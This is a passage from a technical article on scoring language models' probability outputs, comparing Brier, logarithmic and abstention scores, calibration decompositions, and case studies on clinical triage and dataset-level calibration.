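The last bracket doesn't depend on the report. The sum of (p − q)² is zero if the report matches the beliefs and positive otherwise, so only the honest report has the lowest expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score with this property strictly proper. Misreporting raises the expected Brier score by exactly the squared distance between the report and the beliefs. A model that believed N's probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05 would have an expected score of 0.585 if it reported them and 0.948 if it reported C's instead.

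Top-1 accuracy is also proper, but not strictly proper. No report has a higher expected score than an honest one, but any report with the same first choice does equally well, so top-1 accuracy can't distinguish N from C.

Propriety matters to an evaluator because, if a model's probabilities already match the frequencies, no adjustment to them can improve its expected Brier score. This is useful even though most language models have no information about how they will be scored, and so don't tailor their probabilities to the scoring rule. Making the probabilities less informative, for example, can't improve the expected Brier score, but it doesn't necessarily raise expected calibration error.

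Some reports convert the Brier score into a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to a reference forecast's score. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that only matches the reference gets 0. With uniform guessing as the reference, N's skill is 0.29, S's is 0.04 and C's is −0.51. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. A reference score fixed in advance, such as 0.75, keeps the skill score proper because it only rescales the Brier score. The problem arises when the reference is computed from the same outcomes the model is predicting.

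### Mean probability on the correct option

A simpler summary is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option, which needs no squares. As with student tests marked this way, it isn't a proper score, so a higher value isn't necessarily better.

In N's ordering, the correct option comes first on 40% of questions and second on 60%. A model that matched these frequencies, giving 0.40 to the first option and 0.60 to the second, would average 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.52 on the correct option. If it put everything on the second, it would average 0.60, despite giving all its probability to a wrong option on 40% of the questions. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.48 for the calibrated probabilities and 0.80 for the extreme ones. The two measures rank the models differently because the Brier score also includes the sum of squared probabilities, which penalises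 concentration.

The three invented models have average scores of 0.44 (N), 0.41 (C) and 0.28 (S). C's overconfidence therefore barely worsens its score.

Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, report the measure as "expected accuracy". On 874 five-option questions from Polish medical licensing exams, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same top-1 accuracy, 74.6% and 74.3%, but their expected accuracies were 73.6% and 63.7%.

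The name is apt, since the figure is the accuracy one would expect from drawing each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. For someone who uses a model that way, Llama 3.1 was about ten points worse. But the gap doesn't show that its probabilities were worse. Expected accuracy is normally lower than top-1 accuracy in a calibrated model that spreads its probability over several answers: if N's probabilities were calibrated, its top-1 accuracy would be 50% and its expected accuracy 41.5%. Llama 3's two accuracies were nearly equal, as they would be for a model that puts almost all its probability on one letter. With a quarter of its answers wrong, such a model would be overconfident. Bean and colleagues don't report a Brier score, which would help to settle which model's probabilities were better.

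### Two scores with one name

Many papers use "Brier score" for a different quantity. The top-label Brier score considers only the model's first choice and its confidence in it:

top-label Brier score = average of (confidence − 1)² for right answers and confidence² for wrong ones

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1. N's confidence is 0.50, so each of its answers scores 0.25, right or wrong. S scores 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, and C scores 0.565.

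| | Model N | Model C | Model S | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiclass Brier score | 0.535 | 1.130 | 0.720 | 0.750 |
| Top-label Brier score | 0.250 | 0.565 | 0.240 | 0.1875 |

The top-label score reverses the ranking of N and S. N's advantage is that the correct option is its runner-up whenever it is wrong, but the top-label score ignores the runner-up. The only remaining difference is that N's confidence is 0.10 too high, while S's is exactly right.

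In the last column, a uniform guess gets a better top-label score than N or S, although both are right more often. This happens even though S's confidence is perfectly calibrated, because a calibrated answer with confidence c has an expected top-label score of c(1 − c), which is largest, and so worst, at 0.5 and falls towards both ends. Someone who is right 25% of the time and reports 25% confidence therefore gets a better score than someone who is right 40% of the time and reports 40%. In the multiclass version, by contrast, a uniform guess has the worst expected score of any calibrated answer.

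ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the top-label version in *ConfidenceBench* and compare their models with the 0.1875 of a uniform guess. Five of the fifteen models did worse than this. For the worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, overconfidence is the main reason. But a model with 69.4% accuracy that gave a calibrated 0.694 on every question would also fail the comparison, with 0.212, so a score above the baseline doesn't by itself mean that a model's confidence is worse than useless.

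The top-label score is proper only for the model's confidence in its chosen answer, and doesn't reward choosing the best answer. A model that can rule out one distractor with certainty could choose that distractor with 0% confidence and get a perfect score of 0. Its accuracy would be low, so evaluators should report accuracy alongside the top-label score.

Sometimes the data are only sufficient for the top-label version. *WorldReasoner* (2026), an event-forecasting benchmark, records only the selected option and a confidence, and the paper acknowledges that this yields "a reduced multiclass scoring rule". *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports both versions, using "Brier" for the score on the confidence in a single answer and "Multi-Brier" for the score on the whole distribution. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a Multi-Brier score of 0.387 on MedQA, 0.452 on MMLU-Pro and 1.190 on MedXpertQA,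 where a uniform guess would have scored better.

For yes/no questions, Brier's formula counts the error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", while the common short form, (p − y)², counts it once. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), which tests decision models on images, uses the full distribution for questions with several options and the short form for yes/no questions. The two sets of scores are therefore on different scales, and the yes/no scores should be doubled before the two are averaged together.

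When a paper doesn't give its formula, readers can often infer it from the reported scores. Any score above 1 must come from the multiclass version, as must a baseline of 0.75 for guessing among four options. A baseline of 0.1875 for the same guessing indicates the top-label version.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score of 0.16 might come from an accurate model with poorly calibrated confidence or from a less accurate one whose confidence is much higher on its correct answers than on its wrong ones. In 1973, Allan Murphy divided the score into three parts that distinguish such cases. The division is easiest to see with the top-label version.

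Group the answers by confidence. In a group where the confidence is c and the share of right answers is a, the average score is:

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part is the squared calibration error of the group. The second is what would remain if the model had stated the right confidence. According to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026), the meteorologist Sanders had already split the score into two parts in this way. The three-part version divides the second part again. As the derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows, the average of a(1 − a) over the groups equals A(1 − A), where A is the overall accuracy, minus the variance of a between groups. So:

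Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average of (c − a)² over the groups, weighted by size. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the weighted average of (a − A)². It is high when some confidence levels go with much better accuracy than others.
- Uncertainty is A(1 − A).

In the previous section's example with 100 questions, overall accuracy is 0.77. If all the answers in a group have the same confidence, reliability is 0.0085, resolution is 0.0261 and uncertainty is 0.1771, so the Brier score is 0.1595.

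Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive reading of the three terms. If each confidence is replaced with the accuracy of its group (0.95 becomes 0.90, for example), the score improves from 0.1595 to 0.1510, and this improvement is the reliability term. If every confidence is instead replaced with the overall accuracy of 0.77, the score is 0.1771, which is the uncertainty term. Resolution is the difference between 0.1771 and 0.1510, and represents the benefit of telling better answers from worse ones.

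If confidences vary within a group, the three terms usually don't add up exactly to the Brier score, because they are calculated from group averages instead of the original confidences. Siegert's differences between scores always add up to it. Very small groups cause problems for both methods. A group with one answer must have an accuracy of 0 or 1, so chance makes the model look both badly calibrated and highly discriminating.

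The distinction between reliability and resolution matters because, as Zhu and Ebert point out for weather forecasts, statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. Expected calibration error measures the same gap as the reliability term, in absolute instead of squared form, and doesn't measure resolution. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares several ways of getting a confidence from a model. A dedicated confidence output had the highest resolution, 0.064, but a reliability error of about 0.07 roughly cancelled it, leaving a Brier score close to the 0.16 of a constant forecast. Someone who judged this method by calibration error alone would have rejected the most informative one. Token log-probabilities were the only method to combine a small reliability error with a resolution nearly as high.

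Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains in a weather forecast, but in a top-label score it depends on how often the model is right (A), so it differs between models answering the same questions. Subtracting the Brier score from A(1 − A) removes this part and leaves resolution minus reliability. The last column below gives this difference for some of the *ConfidenceBench* results.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Top-label Brier score | Uncertainty | Resolution minus reliability |
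|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is right more often than Opus 4.6, but they have the same Brier score because Opus's confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The human volunteer has the lowest accuracy of the first four but the most informative confidence. GPT-5 Standard and Opus 4.6 are almost equal in accuracy and calibration error, so Opus's better Brier score probably comes mostly from higher resolution. Flash-Lite's negative value means that a constant confidence of 55.3% would have scored much better than the confidences it gave.

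### A decomposition by rank

Murphy's decomposition of the top-label score can't measure partial knowledge, because it leaves out the model's second choice. But Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score can be decomposed in the same way for any finite number of outcomes. The outcomes can be ranks instead of the letters A to D, so that the event to be predicted is whether the correct option comes first, second, third or fourth in the model's ordering.

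This works out especially simply for the three invented models, because each gives the same sorted probabilities on every question. All ten questions therefore form one group. If s₁ to s₄ are the probabilities that a model gives to its four ranks, and f₁ to f₄ are the frequencies with which the correct option stands there, then:

multiclass Brier score = sum of (s − f)² + (1 − sum of f²)

The first term is the calibration error over all ranks. The second is the score the model would get if it assigned each rank a probability equal to its true frequency. In Brier's paper, the same expression is the best score a forecaster can get by making the same forecast every time.

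For N, s is 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 and f is 0.40, 0.60, 0, 0. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.055. The second term is 1 − (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.48.

| | Calibration by rank | Information in the ordering | Multiclass Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model N | 0.055 | 0.48 | 0.535 |
| Model C | 0.650 | 0.48 | 1.130 |
| Model S | 0.0002 | 0.72 | 0.720 |
| Uniform guess | 0 | 0.75 | 0.750 |

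Lower is better in every column. N and C have the same second term, so their scores differ only because of calibration. S is almost perfectly calibrated at every rank, but its ordering contains little information, and correcting its probabilities by rank could not bring its score below 0.72. S's small advantage over a uniform guess comes from its first choices. The second term reflects first and later choices together, so we still need second-choice accuracy on errors to separate them.

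Fully correcting N's probabilities would change its answer on every question. Its second choice is right more often than its first, so the corrected probabilities would be 0.40 for the first and 0.60 for the second, and its top-1 accuracy would rise from 40% to 60%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it can't reorder the options, and no temperature lowers N's Brier score by even 0.0001.

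A real model's sorted probabilities vary between questions, so the simple formula does not hold for the test as a whole. The evaluator can group questions with similar sorted probabilities and calculate the terms within each group, though the terms will add up only approximately. Alternatively, the evaluator can use Siegert's method, which fits a correction on some questions and measures how much it improves the score on others. The improvement is miscalibration, and the rest of the score reflects the limit of what we can learn from the ordering and the probabilities without a better correction.

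### The logarithmic score

The other common proper score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct option, averaged over questions. A perfect score is 0, and a uniform guess over four options scores 1.39.

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Model N | 0.535 | 0.83 |
| Model S | 0.720 | 1.33 |
| Uniform guess | 0.750 | 1.39 |
| Model C | 1.130 | 2.12 |

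Both scores put the models in the same order here. They differ most when the correct option has a tiny probability. If that probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the logarithmic score worsens by 4.6, while the Brier score worsens by only about 0.02. If the probability is zero, the logarithmic score is infinite, and so is the average for the whole test. C gives its third and fourth choices a probability of zero, and its logarithmic score is finite only because neither is ever correct. If one of them were correct on just one question in a thousand, C's logarithmic score would be infinite, but its Brier score would rise by at most 0.002.

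The logarithmic score's severe penalty for giving the correct option zero probability is reasonable if the model really ruled that option out, which is a serious mistake. But zeros also come from rounding and incomplete lists, and then the score depends mostly on the value the evaluator substituted for the zero.

The logarithmic score also doesn't depend on how a model divides the rest of its probability. If the correct option has 0.40, the score is 0.92 whether the other 0.60 is all on one distractor or spread evenly over three. The Brier score is 0.72 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, so it penalizes concentrating the remaining probability on one wrong answer more than spreading it over several. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by Bernardo that, apart from rescaling, only the logarithmic score is both proper and unaffected by how probability is divided among the incorrect options.

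A change can improve one proper score and worsen another. Temperature is usually fitted by minimising the logarithmic score. For N, this sharpens the probabilities and improves the logarithmic score from 0.83 to 0.77, but it worsens the Brier score from 0.535 to 0.556. Both scores would be best if N's probabilities matched its true frequencies of 0.40 and 0.60. The scores move in opposite directions because temperature scaling can't produce that match and the two scores weight the remaining errors differently.

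For yes/no forecasts, Gneiting and Raftery relate proper scores to decisions. Someone who acts on a forecast has a threshold, such as taking an umbrella when the probability of rain is above 20%, which depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Every proper score amounts to a weighted average of the losses of users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 or 1, so that a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. The logarithmic score therefore suits uses where a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk call for different actions.

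### Credit for "I don't know"

Burns (2025) argues in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* that proper scores reward the wrong thing in question answering. In his main example, two models can choose among A, B, C, D and "I don't know", and C is correct. Both give C a probability of 0.40 but divide the rest differently.

| | A | B | C (correct) | D | "I don't know" |
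|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges towards wrong answers | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hedges towards "I don't know" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Burns considers the second model more trustworthy, since much of its doubt would lead to an admission of ignorance and not to a wrong answer. His Distributional Correctness Score reflects this:

DCS = (probability of the correct option − total probability of the wrong ones) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

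It ranges from −1 to 1, and complete abstention scores 0. The first model gets −0.19 and the second gets +0.12. An evaluator can raise or lower the penalty for wrong answers by weighting the two terms in the first bracket.

The Brier score supports his complaint. If "I don't know" counts as a fifth option that is never correct, the first model scores 0.529 and the second 0.537. Both give C the same probability, so the first does slightly better only because its remaining probability is spread a little more evenly. The Brier score treats the 0.39 on "I don't know" just like 0.39 on a distractor.

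But "I don't know" is an action the model takes in response to its uncertainty, not a possible correct answer like A to D. If the evaluator removes this fifth option and rescales the rest, the second model gives C a probability of 0.66, and the scores become 0.528 for the first model and 0.186 for the second. If the evaluator instead reads "I don't know" as complete ignorance and divides its probability equally among the four answers, the scores are 0.529 and 0.347. The second model scores clearly better either way. The awkward result in Burns's example comes from treating an action as an outcome, although the evaluator still has to decide what to infer about the model's beliefs from "I don't know".

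A probability can describe what a model knows about a question with a fixed answer, and the evaluator can check such probabilities against frequencies over many questions. Burns also argues that because exam questions have fixed answers, it is meaningless to ask a model how often each option is correct, but the same argument would apply to a coin that has landed under someone's hand.

He acknowledges that DCS, which is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour, is deliberately not a proper score. He reports results for six models on twelve benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU's exam questions, where its accuracy was 67.8%.

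DCS is not a proper scoring rule, and the best possible report under it is always extreme. With the default weights, a model that gives its top option a probability above one half should put everything on that option, and otherwise it should put everything on "I don't know". Neither report shows which option the model ranks second. Among the invented models, N scores −0.12, C −0.19 and S −0.44, so C scores only 0.07 below N despite its extreme overconfidence. All three would score higher by abstaining on every question, but abstaining would hide N's success in narrowing each question down to two options.

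A proper score measures the quality of a model's beliefs, but whether the model should abstain also depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) represents this with a threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − τ on average, so the model should answer only when p is above τ. Other papers express the same trade-off as a penalty. In one of the instructions tested in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

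Burns's second model shows why no single score for abstaining can suit everyone. If its rescaled probability of 0.66 for C is accurate, it should answer when right and wrong answers count equally, and abstain when a mistake loses three points. Someone who has the probability can apply either rule, but someone who has only a DCS, which is computed with one set of weights, can't work out what the model should have done under another.

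*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore proposes reporting a score for answering and abstaining under stated penalties alongside a strictly proper score, such as Brier's, for the model's confidence in the answers it gave. The abstention rate has to accompany both scores, because a model can improve the second by declining difficult questions, and a model that declines every question has no second score.

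## Reading the measures together

The table below combines the results for models N, C and S from the last three sections. The last column is for a guesser that gives every option a probability of 0.25 and ranks the options at random.

| | Model N | Model C | Model S | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Mean rank | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Second-choice accuracy on errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
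| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiclass Brier score | 0.535 | 1.130 | 0.720 | 0.750 |

The three models have the same top-1 accuracy. Combining this with mean rank gives the correct option's average rank on errors, which is 2 for N and C and 3 for S. The correct option can't rank higher than second on an error, so N's and C's second choices must all be correct, and second-choice accuracy adds nothing new about them. S's second-choice accuracy could be anything from 0%, if the correct option is third on every error, to 50%, if it is second on half the errors and fourth on the rest.

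None of these measures distinguishes N from C. Expected calibration error (ECE) does, but it ranks S best, and S's ECE would be 0 even if its second choices were always right.

The Brier score also depends on how a model divides its probability among the options below first place, which neither the ranks nor ECE reflect. If N gave its four choices 0.50, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.16, its Brier score would rise from 0.535 to 0.718, while every other number in its column would stay the same. The correct option would still come second on every error, but with a probability of 0.18, barely above the 0.16 given to each of the two options below it.

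The Brier score can't replace the other measures, because very different models can get the same score. A calibrated model that answers 65% of questions correctly and whose second choices are random also scores about 0.535. A reader can't tell from the Brier score alone whether a model knows more answers outright or narrows more questions down to two options.

### Combinations of results

High second-choice accuracy with modest confidence, as in model N, is the clearest sign of partial knowledge. The probabilities show that the first choice may be wrong and which option to consider instead, so it makes sense to pass the top two options to a person or a second system that can check them.

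When a model is extremely confident, as model C is, its ordering of the options contains the same knowledge, but its probabilities obscure it. An evaluator can recognise this case from a mean rank better than chance, which shows that the ordering is informative, and a Brier score worse than that of a uniform guess. With four options, a uniform guess scores 0.75 and a calibrated model's expected score is never higher, so a higher score on a long test means that the probabilities are wrong. The ordering can be used as it is, but the probabilities need to be recalibrated first.

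Model S is still useful despite its chance-level second choices, because its ECE is low. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains that a calibrated model's average confidence predicts its accuracy on new questions of the same kind, before anyone knows the answers. Someone who gives S a thousand such questions can expect about 400 right answers, but can't tell which ones they are.

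The post also describes the opposite case. An overconfident model reports 0.9 confidence on half of its answers, which are right 80% of the time, and 0.7 on the other half, which are right 20% of the time. Accepting only the answers at 0.9 gives 80% accuracy, but a user needs questions with known answers to find this out. A user who wanted 80% accuracy and took the reported confidences literally would accept every answer, because the average confidence is 0.8, and would get 50% accuracy.

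In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) conclude that developers should use calibration measures only to decide whether a system needs recalibrating, not to compare systems. If one system has a lower ECE and another a lower error rate, those measures don't settle which is better, but a proper score does. This is good advice for choosing a system to use as it is, but a proper score alone doesn't explain a bad result. A model that guesses blindly and gives each guess a confidence of 0.78 would have about the same Brier score as C (1.13), and only the ranks show that C knows far more.

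Ranking the correct option last more often than chance is a different kind of warning sign. As with second choices, the comparison should use only the questions the model got wrong. With four options, the chance level on those questions is one third. Suppose a model ranks the correct option first on four of ten questions and last on the other six. Its mean rank is 2.8, worse than random ordering, although its top-1 accuracy is above chance. If the correct option were equally likely to come second, third or last on each error, it would come last on all six in only about one in 730 such tests.

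A model that shows this pattern over a long test must be responding to something in the questions that leads it away from the answer, such as a common misconception, because ignorance doesn't produce the pattern. If the correct option has almost no probability, the model probably holds a firm false belief. If the correct option has 0.19 and the second choice 0.21, as in S, the preference is slight. A wrong answer key, or a program that matches probabilities to the wrong letters, can produce the same pattern, so the evaluator should read some of the questions before attributing the pattern to the model.

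### A clinical triage study

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on a task where the best model depends on the measure. The comparison used CARE-Bench, a benchmark that reveals a patient's information in stages. At each stage, or decision point, the model chooses to ask for clarification, advise self-care, recommend nonurgent care or recommend urgent care. The main test had 135 decision points from 62 cases.

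The table also includes a baseline that ignores the patient and assigns each action a probability equal to its frequency in a separate development set. Macro-F1 depends only on first choices. For each action, the F1 score combines the share of its cases that the model finds with how often the model is right when it chooses that action. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the four actions, so rare actions count as much as common ones.

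| | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0.564 | 60.0% | 0.241 | 0.632 |
| GPT Luna | 0.512 | 55.6% | 0.203 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.510 | 57.0% | 0.133 | 0.630 |
| Jev | 0.461 | 53.3% | 0.226 | 0.610 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 48.9% | 0.317 | 0.793 |
| Action frequencies | 0.131 | 35.6% | 0.009 | 0.730 |

Jev had the lowest Brier score but came fourth by macro-F1 and third by ECE, so neither its first choices nor its calibration explains the result. Its confidence may separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than the other models' does, or it may give the correct action more probability than they do when that action isn't its first choice. The second would mean partial knowledge, but the study doesn't report the rank of the correct action, so both remain possible.

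The clarification results give some evidence of partial knowledge. At 37 decision points the right action was to ask for more information, and Jev chose it at only 3 of them. But the probability it gave to clarification was informative. You et al. used the development data to choose a lower threshold for that probability. On the test data, this threshold caught 17 of the 37 points, with false alarms at 16 of the other 98. When they asked Jev separately whether the information was sufficient, it flagged the information as insufficient at 36 of the 37 points, but also at more than half of the other 98.

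DeepSeek Flash had the lowest ECE of the models, but the baseline's was far lower, at 0.009. The baseline always picks nonurgent care with a confidence of 0.365, the frequency of that action in the development data. Nonurgent care was right at 48 of the 135 test points, or 35.6%, so the baseline's confidence almost matched its accuracy. The baseline resembles model S, and its Brier score of 0.730 is hardly better than the 0.750 of a uniform guess. Gemini is closer to C. It chose the right action much more often than the baseline, but it was so overconfident that its Brier score was worse than that of a uniform guess.

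Jev also loses its lead under the logarithmic score. It scored 1.371, which is worse than the baseline's 1.347 and only just better than the 1.386 of a uniform guess. A likely reason is rounding. Jev returns probabilities with two decimal places, so anything below 0.005 becomes zero. You and colleagues replaced zeros with 10⁻¹⁵ before taking logarithms, so one zero on a correct action would score 34.5 and add 0.26 to the average over 135 points. With 0.005 as the replacement, it would add only 0.04. The study doesn't report how many such zeros there were, but if there was even one, whether Jev beats the baseline would depend on the replacement value. The same choice would change the average Brier score by less than 0.0001.

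Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, measured this effect on 495 claims. For each claim, Jev judged whether a document supported it. Ten claims on which Jev was certain and wrong accounted for 62% of its logarithmic score of 1.133. The score fell to 0.544 when the replacement value matched the rounding.

Jev's lead in Brier score is small. Jev improved on a uniform guess by 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 31.1%, or a Brier score of about 0.52 to 0.71. Every other model except Gemini scored within that range, and the study gives no interval for the difference between two models. Gemini's interval runs from 21.5% worse than a uniform guess to 9.2% better. Jev also had the lowest Brier score on the 609 development points and on 181 validation points, which makes its lead more credible. Its fourth place by macro-F1 was less stable, since it came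 second on the development points and third on the validation points.

The models in this comparison also differed in how they gave their probabilities. Jev returned them directly, whereas the other four models wrote theirs as text, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Those four might have scored better with longer reasoning, or if the test had used the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters, so Jev's advantage may come partly from its interface.

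In a second test, You and colleagues used 453 health conversations with three possible answers about emergency care. Jev again had the lowest Brier score, 0.299 against 0.306 for GPT Sol, although Sol had the higher macro-F1. When they reworded one of the three option descriptions, Jev's Brier score fell from 0.302 to 0.284, a change more than twice as large as the gap between the two models.

### One model with several calibration errors

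Deußer and colleagues compared Jev with other models on 37 datasets, using the usual performance measure for each. Jev did better than the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 27 of the datasets and better than the smaller Gemma-4-E4B on all of them. They report an ECE for Jev of 0.028 on questions with listed options and an average of 0.074 over 33 datasets. Both figures are correct, and the steps between them show how much the ECE depends on the method of averaging.

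| Calculation | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 22 datasets with listed options, all answers pooled | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| Same 22, average weighted by number of answers | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| Same 22, each dataset counted equally | 0.061 | 0.068 |
| 33 datasets, each counted equally | 0.074 | 0.075 |

The second row and Qwen's figure in the third are calculated from the published results for each dataset. Pooling the datasets can make errors in opposite directions cancel out, as it did with Laya. This accounts for only 0.005 of Jev's difference, because Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets.

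The largest step comes from how the datasets are weighted. Three large datasets, on which Jev's ECE was between 0.015 and 0.045, supplied 63% of the pooled answers. Jev's worst result, 0.279, was on a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion. That dataset supplied 0.7% of the answers but gets 4.5% of the weight when all 22 datasets count equally.

The last step adds 11 datasets with yes/no questions, on which Jev's average ECE was about 0.10. Its ECE was highest, at 0.264, on a test about void clauses in German consumer contracts, followed by 0.236 on a test about prompt injections, which are texts meant to hijack an AI system.

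The choice of average also changes the comparison between models. Jev's pooled ECE is less than half of Qwen's, mainly because Qwen did worse on Belebele, a large reading test in 122 languages. When every dataset counts equally, the two models' ECEs are about the same. The pooled figure is appropriate for someone whose questions resemble this mixture, while the unweighted average describes calibration across datasets. Neither reliably predicts calibration on a new task, since Jev's ECE on single datasets ranged from 0.003 to 0.279.

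Which question format does better depends on the test. Deußer and colleagues found a lower pooled ECE for listed options (0.028) than for single yes/no questions (0.052). The yes/no format was clearly better in Porcedda's test with known probabilities, which measures a different ability.

### Good ranking with poor decisions

In a yes/no task, a model can order the cases well but still decide badly, because a fixed threshold turns each probability into a decision. Here the AUROC compares "yes" cases with "no" cases instead of right answers with wrong ones.

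On the prompt injections, Jev's AUROC was 0.982, so it ranked nearly all the attacks above the harmless texts. But at a threshold of 0.5, it found only half of the attacks, with no false alarms. It gave the other half probabilities below 0.5, which were still high compared with those it gave the harmless texts.

The opposite error appeared when Deußer and colleagues asked about many labels at once, such as 28 emotions in one text. Jev's average probability of "yes" was 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that a text usually expresses only one or two emotions. On a test with eight types of unfair clause in terms of service, its average AUROC was 0.994, but its F1 score, calculated over all the labels together, was 0.50. Choosing thresholds on 1,000 training examples raised the F1 score to 0.75.

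Changing the threshold doesn't help when the ranking is poor. On the German contract clauses, Jev's F1 score was 0.20, and 0.5 was already the best threshold on the training examples. Its AUROC was only 0.784, so it often ranked valid clauses above void ones. Although F1 was low on both contract tests, they therefore need different remedies.

### A reporting procedure

Before the test, the evaluator should choose the prompt, the method of getting probabilities, the replacement for zero probabilities, the bins for ECE and the version of the Brier score. The evaluator should then report top-1 accuracy, the number of errors and how often the model's second choice was correct on them, either top-k accuracy at every k or the mean rank, ECE and whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, and the multiclass Brier score.

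Each score needs a baseline that ignores the question. On an exam with shuffled options, every letter is correct about equally often, so uniform probabilities are enough. When the options are the same for every question, as in the triage study, a better baseline uses how often each option was correct in separate data. Ferrer and Ramos recommend normalising proper scores to make them easier to interpret. Dividing the triage Brier scores by the baseline's 0.730 gives 0.84 for Jev and 1.09 for Gemini, where a value above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline.

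Resampling gives an interval for each score. The evaluator randomly draws as many questions as the test contains, allowing duplicates, recalculates the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Related questions have to be drawn together, so You et al. drew whole patient cases instead of single decision points. Treating the 135 decision points as independent would usually have made the intervals too narrow.

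These intervals don't include the variation between runs of the same model. In do Rosario and Atef's results, Jev was run twice on the same 495 claims. Its balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, was 72.4% in the first run and 73.3% in the second. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8%, so the difference between Jev's two runs (0.9 points) was larger than the difference between its second run and Astra (0.5 points).

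To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same questions and calculate the difference between their scores in every resample. Checking whether the two models' intervals overlap is less sensitive, because they can overlap even when the difference is clear. Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.6 points lower than Astra's, and the interval for the difference (Jev minus Astra) ran from −5.6 to 4.5 points. Jev alone was right on 41 claims and Astra alone on 34, a split that could easily arise by chance.

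Despite that result, Jev approved more of the unsupported claims than Astra did (23.2% versus 14.1%), and the interval for the difference, 4.6 to 13.6 points, excludes zero. Paired comparisons should therefore cover each measure that matters for the intended use. For partial knowledge, that includes second-choice accuracy on the questions that both models got wrong.

Finally, the evaluator should report the proper scores before and after recalibration, and should fit the correction on separate questions. Ferrer and Ramos call the improvement in score the calibration loss. It is large for C and almost zero for S.

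In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) recalibrated models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They used Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of each probability by one number and adds another. They fitted these two numbers on 2,257 query-passage pairs from 2019 and tested the correction on 2,786 pairs from 2021. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale for yes/no outcomes, Jev's score fell from 0.213 to 0.147, and that of MiniLM, a small model for ranking search results, fell from 0.476 to 0.188. Most of the original gap between the two models was therefore due to miscalibration, and the rest came mainly from Jev's better separation of relevant and irrelevant passages.

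Recalibration also made the results less sensitive to wording. Across eight versions of the question, Jev's uncorrected Brier score ranged from 0.196 to 0.322, but its corrected score was never above 0.156.

The correction didn't carry over reliably to other subjects. On four collections from new fields, including news articles and COVID-19 research, it worsened Jev's average Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214, although it improved the logarithmic score on all four. A corrected score should therefore always appear next to the uncorrected one, with a description of the questions used to fit the correction.

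## How the set of options changes the scores

Adding, replacing or reordering the options can change all four measures even when the model and the questions stay the same. Some of the change follows arithmetically from the number of options. With ten options instead of four, chance accuracy falls from 25% to 10%, the mean rank of a random ordering rises from 2.5 to 5.5, and the Brier score of a uniform guess rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

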